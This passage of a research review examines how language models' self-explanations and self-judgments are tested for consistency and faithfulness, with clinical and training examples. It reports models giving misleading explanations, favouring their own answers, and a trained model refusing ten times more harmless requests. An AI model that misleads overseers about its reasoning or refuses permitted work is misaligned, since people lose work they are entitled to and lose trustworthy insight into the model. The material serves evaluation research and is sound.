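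Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated consistency from a tendency to agree. GPT-4o's results suggest that this problem could be serious. GPT-4o was among the most inconsistent models in the incoherence test, where a model that always agreed would have scored no better than chance, but it scored close to the maximum on several tasks in the newer tests. The two studies used different concepts, so other explanations are possible.

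Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the opposite pattern. It approved only 39% of the attribute lists it had meant to be right and 26% of its own lists of examples. It rejected every list in which it had been asked to include a false attribute. It may have judged unusually strictly, or it may have noticed real mistakes, since one bad item makes a whole list wrong. A low agreement score can therefore come from careful checking.

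Evaluators could control for both tendencies by asking half of the questions in a form where "no" is the consistent reply.

### Consistency and clinical mistakes

A developer choosing between two models with similar benchmark scores might prefer the more consistent one, especially if the model must check its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether this is wise in medicine, using 215 mistakes that physicians had confirmed in models' medical advice. In one, a patient's seizures had increased from about one a month to one or two a week, and the model recommended contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow". The patient needed to do so the same day or go to an emergency department.

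The researchers computed three figures for each combination of a model and one of 49 medical concepts, such as epilepsy or triage:

- **Vulnerability to mistakes** is the share of the known mistakes about the concept that the model repeated. A mistake that involved several concepts was divided equally among them, so that it counted only once overall.
- **Benchmark accuracy** is the share of related questions that the model got right on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It averaged 90%.
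- **Consistency** is the average chance-corrected agreement over the twelve tests.

They then fitted the equation

log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × accuracy + β₂ × consistency

and estimated β₂ at 1.116, so more consistent models repeated more mistakes at the same benchmark accuracy. Suppose two models are equally accurate but differ by 0.2 in consistency, which is about one standard deviation in these data. The more consistent model then has e^(0.2 × 1.116), or about 1.25, times the odds of repeating a mistake. If the other model repeats 30% of them, this one repeats about 35%.

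How firm this result is depends on how the researchers analysed it:

| Analysis | β₂ | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests, errors clustered by concept | 1.116 | 0.224 | Below 0.000001 |
| All tests, errors clustered by concept and model | 1.116 | 0.533 | 0.036 |
| Without the test of incomplete reasoning, errors clustered by concept and model | 0.617 | 0.521 | 0.236 |
| Comparing concepts within each model | 0.147 | 0.334 | 0.66 |

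Clustering accounts for the dependence between observations on the same concept or from the same model. The second row is the fairer test, because most of the relevant variation in consistency is between models. There are 440 observations but apparently only nine models, because Google discontinued access to Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the project. The 95% confidence interval for β₂ runs from about 0.07 to 2.16, and it may be too narrow, because clustered standard errors are often too small with so few clusters.

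The study did not detect this link within a model, where mistakes were not detectably more likely to be repeated for the concepts the model handled most consistently. A hospital therefore can't use the score to decide which of a model's answers to distrust. The difference between models also has many possible explanations, because the models vary in age, training and style. One is a tendency to agree, which would raise the consistency score and could also make a model too ready to accept a patient's own account. The study did not test this, and Mancoridis and Hitzig stress that their analysis is observational and does not show that consistency causes mistakes.

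The third row shows that removing a single test cuts the coefficient by 45%. In that test, a model has to give a right answer with reasoning that lacks a key step, and later recognise that the reasoning is incomplete. Mancoridis and Hitzig note that many of the clinical mistakes about triage are also omissions, such as a missing warning about when to seek urgent care. But this resemblance does not explain why higher scores went with more mistakes, because a model earns the point by recognising the gap, which ought to be a useful skill in a clinic. How readily a model leaves things out when it writes may matter more. A model that always gives full reasons would lose the point, even if it correctly judged its explanation to be complete.

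The list of mistakes also has limits. It covers known errors, so a model that makes different ones could look safe. A language model extracted the mistakes and assigned the concepts before the physicians checked the cases. Coverage is uneven, and about a third of the 440 observations rest on one mistake or less after the evidence is divided among concepts.

The result is still a good reason not to choose a medical model based on its consistency score, but it is much weaker evidence that more consistent models are generally less safe.

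### Recognising a fact and producing it

Recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one. This difference, called the generation-verification gap, affects every test in which a model judges its own output. In *The Future of Facts* (May 2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre trained eight open models on 150 invented facts to study how the gap arises. One such fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models saw each fact in ten differently worded sentences. The researchers then asked them for the cure and, separately, whether a named drug was the cure, using both right and wrong names.

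All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. At one stage, a model could verify them well above chance and still almost never give the answer itself. More training usually closed the gap, although it remained in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models. Training the models on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off.

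The researchers also trained the models on sentences that gave new answers in place of the original facts. The models then produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. A test of generator-evaluator agreement would miss this because it only checks whether the model approves the answer it gave. To detect the contradiction, the test has to cover alternative answers as well.

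Davidson and colleagues found traces of the same problem when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about weekly music charts. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later.

They also tested these model families on closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half of the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Averaged over the three subjects, the largest models did as follows:

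| Model | Produces the answer | Verifies correctly | Verification, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 0.66 |

The published gaps of 28 and 18 percentage points compare open questions with yes-or-no questions and don't correct for guessing. The last column applies the usual correction, and the gaps disappear. A model that could verify only the 45% of facts it can produce, and guessed at random on the rest, would be right 72.5% of the time. The averages are therefore poor evidence of a gap in these models. The basketball results are better evidence, because 80% and 88% average to 84%, or 68% after correction, compared with 50% for producing the score. The experiments with invented facts also show a real gap, because the models could hardly ever produce those facts but verified them well above chance.

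More reasoning did not make the models better at producing facts, but it made the GPT models more likely to answer "yes". At medium effort, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of right statements, up from 71% at low effort, but rejected only 43% of wrong ones, down from 54%. An evaluator who asked only about the model's right answers would have seen a large improvement.

### Judging harder answers as models improve

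The gap also appears on questions that require reasoning. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to screen answers to unsolved questions. They tested their methods on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark with known answers. Models answered the questions and judged other models' answers without the answer key. From OpenAI's o3-mini to o4-mini and o3, accuracy in judging rose faster than accuracy in answering. The strongest, o3, answered about 20% of the questions correctly but judged about 65% of answers correctly.

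These two percentages are hard to compare because most of the answers were wrong. In the set that Nie and colleagues used to compare judging methods, the published figures imply that only 65 of 500 answers, or 13%, were right. A judge that rejected every answer would have been correct 87% of the time, more often than any of their methods. With a simple prompt, o3-mini accepted about 440 of the 500 answers and judged 24% correctly, while o3 accepted fewer and judged 58% correctly. Much of the improvement in judging may therefore come from rejecting more answers.

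o3 was also somewhat better than o3-mini at telling right answers from wrong ones. Of the answers o3 accepted, 21% were right, compared with 14% for o3-mini. The best method accepted an answer only when repeated checks by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all agreed that it was right. This raised the share to 40%, but the method accepted only a quarter of the right answers.

The models also overrated their own answers or those of related models. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated every model's. A series of checks by o3 removed most of this bias. Skill at answering did not guarantee skill at judging, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but was a worse judge when both used a simple prompt. A model's verdicts on its own work therefore depend on how skilled and lenient a judge it is, as well as on what it knows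 about the subject.

### Training a model to agree with its own judgments

If a model judges better than it writes, its judgments could help improve its writing. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method for this called FLORA, which compares how likely a model is to write a response with how likely it is to call the response correct.

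The two probabilities should not simply match. A model that has to name a noble gas will say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", although both are right. Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this with an idealised speaker who is unsure which answers are right, but never gives one that it believes to be wrong unless someone asks for a wrong answer. Let V be the probability that the speaker considers an answer right, G the probability of giving it when asked for a right answer, and G′ the probability of giving it when asked for a wrong one. Then

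G = V × a

G′ = (1 − V) × b

where a is the average chance of choosing this answer when the speaker believes it is right, and b the average chance of choosing it as a wrong answer when the speaker believes it is wrong. Dividing one equation by the other gives

V / (1 − V) = (G / G′) × (b / a)

If the answer comes to mind equally easily in both situations, b / a is 1 and drops out. The corrected score for a response is then

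s = log G − log G′

Suppose the model says "helium" with probability 0.4 when asked for a noble gas and 0.004 when asked for something that is not a noble gas. For "oganesson", the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.00001. Both ratios are 100, so both answers get the same score, and V should be about 99% for each. The researchers also tried a version that needs less computation, which replaces G′ with the probability of the response without any question. Nobody can measure b / a directly, so the assumption that it is close to 1 remains untested.

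In training, the model sees pairs of responses to the same request, one of which it clearly judges to be better. FLORA minimises

−log σ(s(better) − s(worse))

where σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the better response pulls ahead. For responses with known correctness, two further terms train the model to write the right ones and to judge them all correctly. FLORA therefore depends partly on outside answers and does not learn from agreement alone.

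Rodriguez and colleagues tested FLORA on following detailed instructions, writing Python code and naming members of categories, such as kinds of furniture. They measured how well the corrected score ranked right responses above wrong ones (AUROC) and how closely it followed the model's own judgments (correlation). The table gives the version of FLORA with the higher AUROC in each case:

| Task and model | AUROC before | AUROC after FLORA | Best AUROC without FLORA | Correlation before | Correlation after FLORA |
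|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 0.782 | 0.851 | 0.782 | 0.355 | 0.628 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.693 | 0.796 | 0.754 | 0.215 | 0.433 |
| Code, Gemma 4 31B | 0.729 | 0.942 | 0.869 | 0.224 | 0.763 |
| Code, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.657 | 0.889 | 0.941 | 0.304 | 0.685 |
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 0.812 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.480 | 0.738 |
| Categories, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.735 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.429 | 0.694 |

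Agreement rose in every case, and so did the ability to rank right responses above wrong ones. The gains did not come from worse judging. Gemma 4's judging accuracy on the coding task rose from 71% to 88%, and the small declines on the category task were within the margin of error. Neither version of FLORA worked best in every case. The version that succeeded with Gemma 4 on the coding task lowered Gemma 2's AUROC on instructions from 0.782 to 0.608.

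Some of the original disagreement came from how it was measured. Before any training, correcting Gemma 2's scores for frequency raised its AUROC on instructions from 0.575 to 0.810 and the correlation from 0.163 to 0.440.

More agreement also did not always mean more correctness. For Qwen's code, ordinary training on the labelled examples gave the best AUROC, 0.941, but a correlation of only 0.563, while FLORA produced closer agreement but a lower AUROC. The AUROC measures how well a model ranks a fixed set of responses, many of them written by other models. Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that FLORA improves the answers a model gives.

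## Predicting a model's later answers from its explanation

When a model judges its own text, mistakes in the judging are hard to separate from mistakes in the text. Some explanations need no judge because a computer can run them. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) used number sequences for this reason. In one conversation, a model saw the start of a sequence and wrote the rule behind it as a line of Python code. In another, it saw the same numbers and gave the next one. The researchers then checked whether the rule produced the whole sequence, including the model's continuation.

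The test uses sequences with more than one right continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under the rule 4x + 3, where x increases by one with each term, but with a second 15 under a rule that multiplies x by three and then changes the last two binary digits of the result to ones. If a model answers "19" but states the second rule, its answer and its rule are each correct but contradict each other, so the test can detect inconsistency even when a model makes no errors.

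The table also gives the models' accuracy on ordinary sequences, which have only one right continuation:

| Model | States the right rule | Continues correctly | Rule and continuation agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 31.2% | 66.0% | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.3% | 77.6% | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 59.1% | 78.6% | 82.2% | 15.2% |

Agreement rose with ability and was far above chance. But the last column assumes that a model picks at random among valid answers. A model biased toward simple rules would give 4x + 3 both times, even if nothing else connected its two answers.

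The models assessed their own consistency poorly. When the researchers showed each model its own rule and continuation and asked whether the two matched, the weaker models tended to answer yes even when the two didn't match. GPT-4, however, greatly underestimated its consistency.

A consistent model may also have other correct answers available. Text-davinci-003, the only one of the three models whose probabilities the researchers could see, almost always gave the other correct continuations higher probabilities than the incorrect ones. All three models are long outdated, but few later tests compare explanations with answers as precisely.

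### Counterfactual simulatability

Most explanations are ordinary prose, so a reader has to work out what they imply about other questions. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used this example to introduce counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question, called counterfactuals.

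GPT-4 once answered that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca, because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. It then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

For each explanation of a yes-or-no answer, language models wrote ten follow-up questions. Three people judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it did not. They scored the rest by precision:

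precision = (1 / |C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

C* is the set of remaining questions, h(x′) is the observer's predicted answer to question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The expression 1[...] equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the observer predicts eight of ten answers correctly, precision is 0.8.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise.

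To check that precision could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it explain the wrong answer instead. Precision was 38.2 for these forced explanations and 83.4 for normal ones. The forced score is below 50 probably because the model kept answering the follow-up questions in line with its original answer. The check shows that precision can detect an explanation of an answer the model wouldn't otherwise give, but not that it can rank two normal explanations.

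These results are now out of date. The measure also lacks a baseline, even with newer models, so an observer might have predicted many of the answers without reading the explanation.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues added a baseline in the study they presented at ICML in 2026. Their test has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A predictor, which is also a language model, sees the question, the answer and a similar question. It predicts how the model under test will answer the similar question.
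3. The predictor does this again with the explanation in view.
4. The model under test answers the similar question, and the researchers score both predictions.

The normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the predictor's errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

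The questions came from seven popular datasets. A model might have to predict whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave a company, or choose whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident. The similar questions came from the same datasets and differed from the original question in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Automated edits can produce incoherent cases, such as medically inconsistent patients, and using existing data avoids them.

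Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. They used five models as predictors, including some of the 18. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models had higher gains, but the researchers found no clear trend among the proprietary models. The gains varied more by subject, averaging 42.8% across all the models on diabetes prediction and 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

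The measure also solves a problem with older tests of faithfulness. Those tests planted a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and checked whether a model that followed the hint admitted it. Newer models seldom follow such hints, which leaves the tests few cases to check. According to Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic stopped using the hint method with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

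Part of the shortfall from a perfect gain comes from randomness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can answer the same input differently on different runs, and that removing a comma can change its output. No explanation could make such answers fully predictable. To measure the effect, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer every similar question many times and calculated the gain of an ideal predictor that always chose the most common answer:

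| Model | Actual gain | Highest possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

Randomness therefore explains some of the missing gain, but more than half of what was achievable is still missing.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer, as GPT-5.2's did in the earlier swerving example. Among the models with published rates, this happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model. It is unclear from the published definition whether the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so some of these may be hard cases.

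The misleading explanations seldom looked like attempts to hide social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant information.

### Whether models explain themselves better than others can

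A predictor could benefit from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They averaged the gains over the three strongest models in each family:

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
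| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation was more useful than a substitute in every family, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is small. The substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the explanations' usefulness came from information about the case or about how models in general tend to judge it.

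The remaining advantage could have several sources. Models that reason before answering can draw on that reasoning when they explain their answers, but the Gemma models had an advantage without reasoning first. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to inspect its own decision process, or may have learned facts about itself in training. The advantage could also arise without self-knowledge, since training that makes a model give great weight to chest pain may also make it likely to mention chest pain when it explains a diagnosis.

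### Which explanations help, and whom they help

Two 2026 studies by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth of the University of Vienna show how much the results depend on the observer and the question. In the January study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, reading the explanations improved people's accuracy by only two percentage points, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Two models that served as predictors improved far more, the weaker by about 30 points on average and the stronger by about 15.

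Much of this contrast may arise because the people always had to guess, while the models first decided whether the information allowed a prediction. Without explanations, the weaker model scored 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions. That is below chance, which suggests that the study counted declining to predict as an error. If so, the models improved partly because they declined less often.

Models may also be poor substitutes for human readers. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. In the January study, however, the model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

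The gain from explanations also depended on how the follow-up questions were written. People gained four to six points from explanations when the researchers wrote the follow-up by adding background facts to the original question, replacing a key term or reversing an assumption. They gained nothing, on average, when language models wrote the questions freely.

The participants' comments help explain these results. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that participants could apply to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Some explanations led participants to abandon a correct guess. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

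For the June study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations that models write with feature attributions. An attribution method changes parts of the input, records how the output responds, and lists the parts with the most influence. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. There were 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly:

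| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini to sound more natural | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

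Explanations written after the answer helped the predictor only a little, and less than a plain statement of which sentence had mattered most. More fluent wording did not help. In the January study, which used yes-or-no questions on general knowledge without a passage, reasoning before the answer and explanations after it worked about equally well.

Step-by-step reasoning may have done so well in June because of the passage. Both questions concern the same text, so the reasoning for the first can contain facts directly relevant to the second. In one case, the model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded.

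Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the improvement came from information that was not specific to Llama. The substitution experiment by Mayne and colleagues had a similar result.

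### Whether an explanation is sufficient

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out much of what determined the answer. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) therefore set a higher standard in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*. They call an explanation sufficient if it has enough information to account for the model's output, so that other inputs with the same explanation would lead to the same output.

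Whether an explanation is sufficient to predict a model's other answers depends on which other inputs are possible. Suppose a model explains that an animal can fly because it is a bird, but says that penguins can't fly. The explanation is sufficient if people only ask about eagles and sparrows, but not if they also ask about penguins. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that if a model's output can vary among inputs that share an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another.

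An evaluator therefore has to specify the distribution, and the researchers let the model do so. Their method, self-consistent sufficiency, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The model sees the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to it.
3. The model answers these new inputs in the ordinary way.
4. The researchers compare the distribution of the new answers with that of the original one.

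For example, if a model answers that a patient probably has heart disease and gives age and chest pain as the reasons, it then has to invent other patients to whom that explanation could apply. If it diagnoses some of them differently, its diagnoses must depend on something besides age and chest pain.

Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, even though the models had chosen the alternative inputs themselves. Sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy. Some failures could come from the second step, since a model may write inputs that do not fit its explanation.

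This result is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' positive result, since an explanation that removes a third of a predictor's errors is useful even though most of the errors remain.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about short explanations in which a model names the three factors that most influenced its output. The study measured the factors' actual influence by altering them, and the three that a model named were not reliably the three strongest. It also warns that a model may name the same factors in the same order every time even if its output depends more on others, so getting the same explanation repeatedly does not replace testing what it implies.

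Other tests show a much clearer benefit from size. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to explain an answer by making a small edit to the input that would reverse the answer. With each doubling of model size, the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points. A model can succeed at this by finding a single change that affects its answer, whereas a sufficient explanation has to cover everything that matters.

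### How a model decides and what it knows

All of these tests measure how predictable a model's decisions are from its explanations. This overlaps with what the model knows, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model might diagnose heart disease in everyone over 60 and say so. A predictor who read that explanation would predict the model's diagnosis correctly every time. The gain could therefore reach 1 even though many of the diagnoses would be wrong, because the formula does not include whether the model's answers are correct.

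Conversely, a model's later answers can be hard to predict from its explanation when the model knows more than the explanation suggests. For example, a model might say that all birds can fly and later say that penguins can't.

Predictions can also fail because the observer doesn't know what the model believes. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea one. The next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation gives the pea's weight, but the observer also needs to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. A dollar bill weighs about one gram, but a model that believed it weighed two would answer "no" and still be consistent with its explanation.

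Chen and colleagues told observers to fill such gaps with their own knowledge, since finding out what the model believes each time would take too long. They acknowledge that this can lead observers to misjudge the model. A model that explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, but does not know that pigs are omnivores, may answer that pigs can't use chopsticks. The observer would count this answer as inconsistent with the explanation, even though it isn't.

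Mayne and colleagues avoid most of these cases by changing at most two features of a question. This gives a cleaner measure of how a model decides, but it also removes many of the questions that would show what the model knows. To find out whether a model knows what a dollar bill weighs, an evaluator should ask it directly and check the answer against an outside source.

Such a method assumes that a model has beliefs stable enough to be worth asking about. Smolin and Wilder (2026) found some support for this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They inferred beliefs from models' outputs and tested how well those beliefs predicted other outputs. More capable models were generally more predictable, and they conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs.

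*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) agrees with Parcalabescu and Frank that comparing outputs cannot measure faithfulness, a claim that others dispute.

### Training on agreement between explanations and answers

If a model's explanations predict its behaviour poorly, developers can train it to make the two agree. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this with artificial examples in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*. They gave GPT-4 a question and an explanation and had it write related questions. Claude 2 then answered those questions consistently with the original explanation, and the researchers trained Llama 2 13B on the results.

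Consistency here is the share of follow-up answers that matched what a reader of the explanation would expect. Training raised it from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four sets of questions used in training and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. Accuracy rose by two to three points.

Some of the improvement came from better explanations and some from changed answers. In one case, the model gave its explanation, that one superhero film had come out a year after another, in almost the same words as before, but the share of its later answers consistent with that explanation rose from 6% to 95%.

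The method does not itself favour true answers. The paper illustrates this with the training example "all birds can fly so penguins can fly", which is consistent but false. When Llama 2 wrote its own training examples, consistency rose by 4.4% of its previous value but accuracy fell by 5.4%.

The study also measured the correlation between consistency and accuracy across questions. It averaged 0.099 before training and 0.185 afterwards, so consistency accounted for about 1% of the variation in accuracy before training and 3% after it. An inconsistent explanation was therefore a very weak sign that the answer was wrong. The model is old, and newer ones may show a stronger link.

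More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds a factor to a question and checks whether the model's decision changes. The model earns a reward for mentioning the factor in its explanation if the decision changed, or for leaving it out if the decision stayed the same.

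### Self-CTRL

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train a model on general descriptions of its own behaviour. The model describes how it handles a type of request in one context and responds to an actual request in another. A scoring function φ then measures how well the description fits the response. Training minimises

loss = −E[φ(explanation, behaviour)]

where E is the average over the explanations and behaviours that the model produces. There are two ways to reduce this loss. Explanation training changes the descriptions to fit the behaviour, and behaviour training changes the behaviour to fit the descriptions. A weight λ combines them:

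loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

The first experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. The researchers trained a model to produce flips of every coin but told it the probabilities of only 50. For 40 of the rest, Self-CTRL compared the probability that the model stated with the flips it produced. The score was the logarithm of the probability of those flips if the stated figure were true. Suppose the model produces seven heads in ten flips. If it states 0.7, the score is

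7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3 = −6.1

If it states 0.2, the score is −11.9, so training pushes its statement towards 0.7.

The last ten coins tested whether the skill carried over. The measure was R², which is 1 if the stated probabilities match the frequencies in the model's own flips and 0 if they are no better than stating the average every time. Training on agreement raised it from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true probabilities of all the other coins reached 0.62. Ten coins is a small sample, but the result is relevant to the gap between using and stating knowledge, which also appeared in the grammar tests. The model's behaviour already reflected the probabilities, and the training helped it to state them without an answer key.

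In the second experiment, on refusals, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described what it would and would not do when, for example, a user asked for hate speech, and then responded to such requests. No program can decide whether a response follows a rule written in prose, so Llama itself judged the responses, acting as a jury in which each juror took a different ethical view.

Outside tests gave mixed results, depending on what the training had changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the model's descriptions. Before training, the normalized simulatability gain was −0.09, so the descriptions slightly misled the predictor. Explanation training raised it to 0.81. Gemini also wrote requests that the model should have refused according to its own description. The model refused 36% of them before explanation training and 92% afterwards.

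Behaviour training made the model safer but no easier to predict. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%. The simulatability gain fell to −0.29, meaning that Gemini predicted better without reading the model's descriptions, even though Llama's jury had rated the responses as more consistent with them. A model's own rating of whether its words and actions agree can therefore be a poor guide to what an outsider would conclude. Refusals of harmless requests also rose from 1% to 10%, a larger side effect than the paper's summary suggests. Training descriptions and behaviour equally gave a gain of 0.66, with 3.5% of HarmBench requests succeeding.

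Rewarding agreement alone can produce useless explanations. In early attempts, the model often ended up describing every situation with the principle "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour and so doesn't help predict what the model will do. A model that refused every request and said so would also be perfectly consistent. To discourage both, Pres and colleagues asked for specific conditions in each description and penalised needless refusals. Having jurors with different ethical views also helped, because such jurors tend to disagree about whether a response follows a vague rule.

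The training requests must also include both cases where a rule applies and cases where it doesn't. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that its behaviour seldom tested what it had said about refusing, and a vague description could score as well as a precise one.

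## What a high or low consistency score shows

A consistency score compares the answer that follows from the model's explanation with the answer the model gives later, and both can be wrong. A simple probability model with made-up numbers shows how errors in each affect the score.

### A simple model of agreement

Suppose a model writes a quiz about radioactive decay and later takes it. Let a be the probability that an answer in its key is right, b the probability that its later answer is right, and c the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If errors in the key and in the later answers are independent,

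agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)c

The first term covers questions where both answers are right, and the second covers questions where both are wrong in the same way. With four options per question, two wrong answers picked at random coincide a third of the time, so c = 1/3. If the key is 95% right and the later answers are 80% right,

agreement = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 1/3 = 0.763

Swapping a and b doesn't change the score. A model that writes good keys but answers poorly gets the same score as one that writes poor keys but answers well, so you can't tell from the score which step failed.

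The consistency score does set some limits on accuracy, even if the errors are not independent, as long as each question has exactly one right answer. When two answers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the error rates of the key and the later answers must add up to at least the rate of disagreement, here 23.7%. The two accuracies also can't differ by more than that rate, because the answers disagree whenever only one of them is right. If experts check the key and find that 95% of it is right, the evaluator knows that between 71% and 81% of the later answers are right without having anyone grade them.

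### When the errors are shared

Independence is a generous assumption when the same model writes both the key and the later answers. The table shows what happens if both are right 80% of the time and only the overlap between their errors changes:

| Errors in the key and the later answers | Agreement | Share of matching answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and wrong answers coincide a third of the time | 0.653 | 2% |
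| On the same questions, and wrong answers coincide a third of the time | 0.867 | 8% |
| Identical | 1.00 | 20% |

The score rises from 0.653 to 1.00 although accuracy stays the same. A high score shows that the model's answers are stable and that its key and its later answers are about equally accurate. It can't show how accurate they are, because a model with a perfect score could be wrong about everything.

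Errors usually overlap only in part. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this case. They consider two models that judge the same false claims, but the mathematics also applies to one model that judges them twice. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the share of false claims accepted both times is

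p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If a model's explanations and answers are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong in 4% of cases when the correlation between their errors is 0, 8.8% when it is 0.3, and 20% when it is 1.

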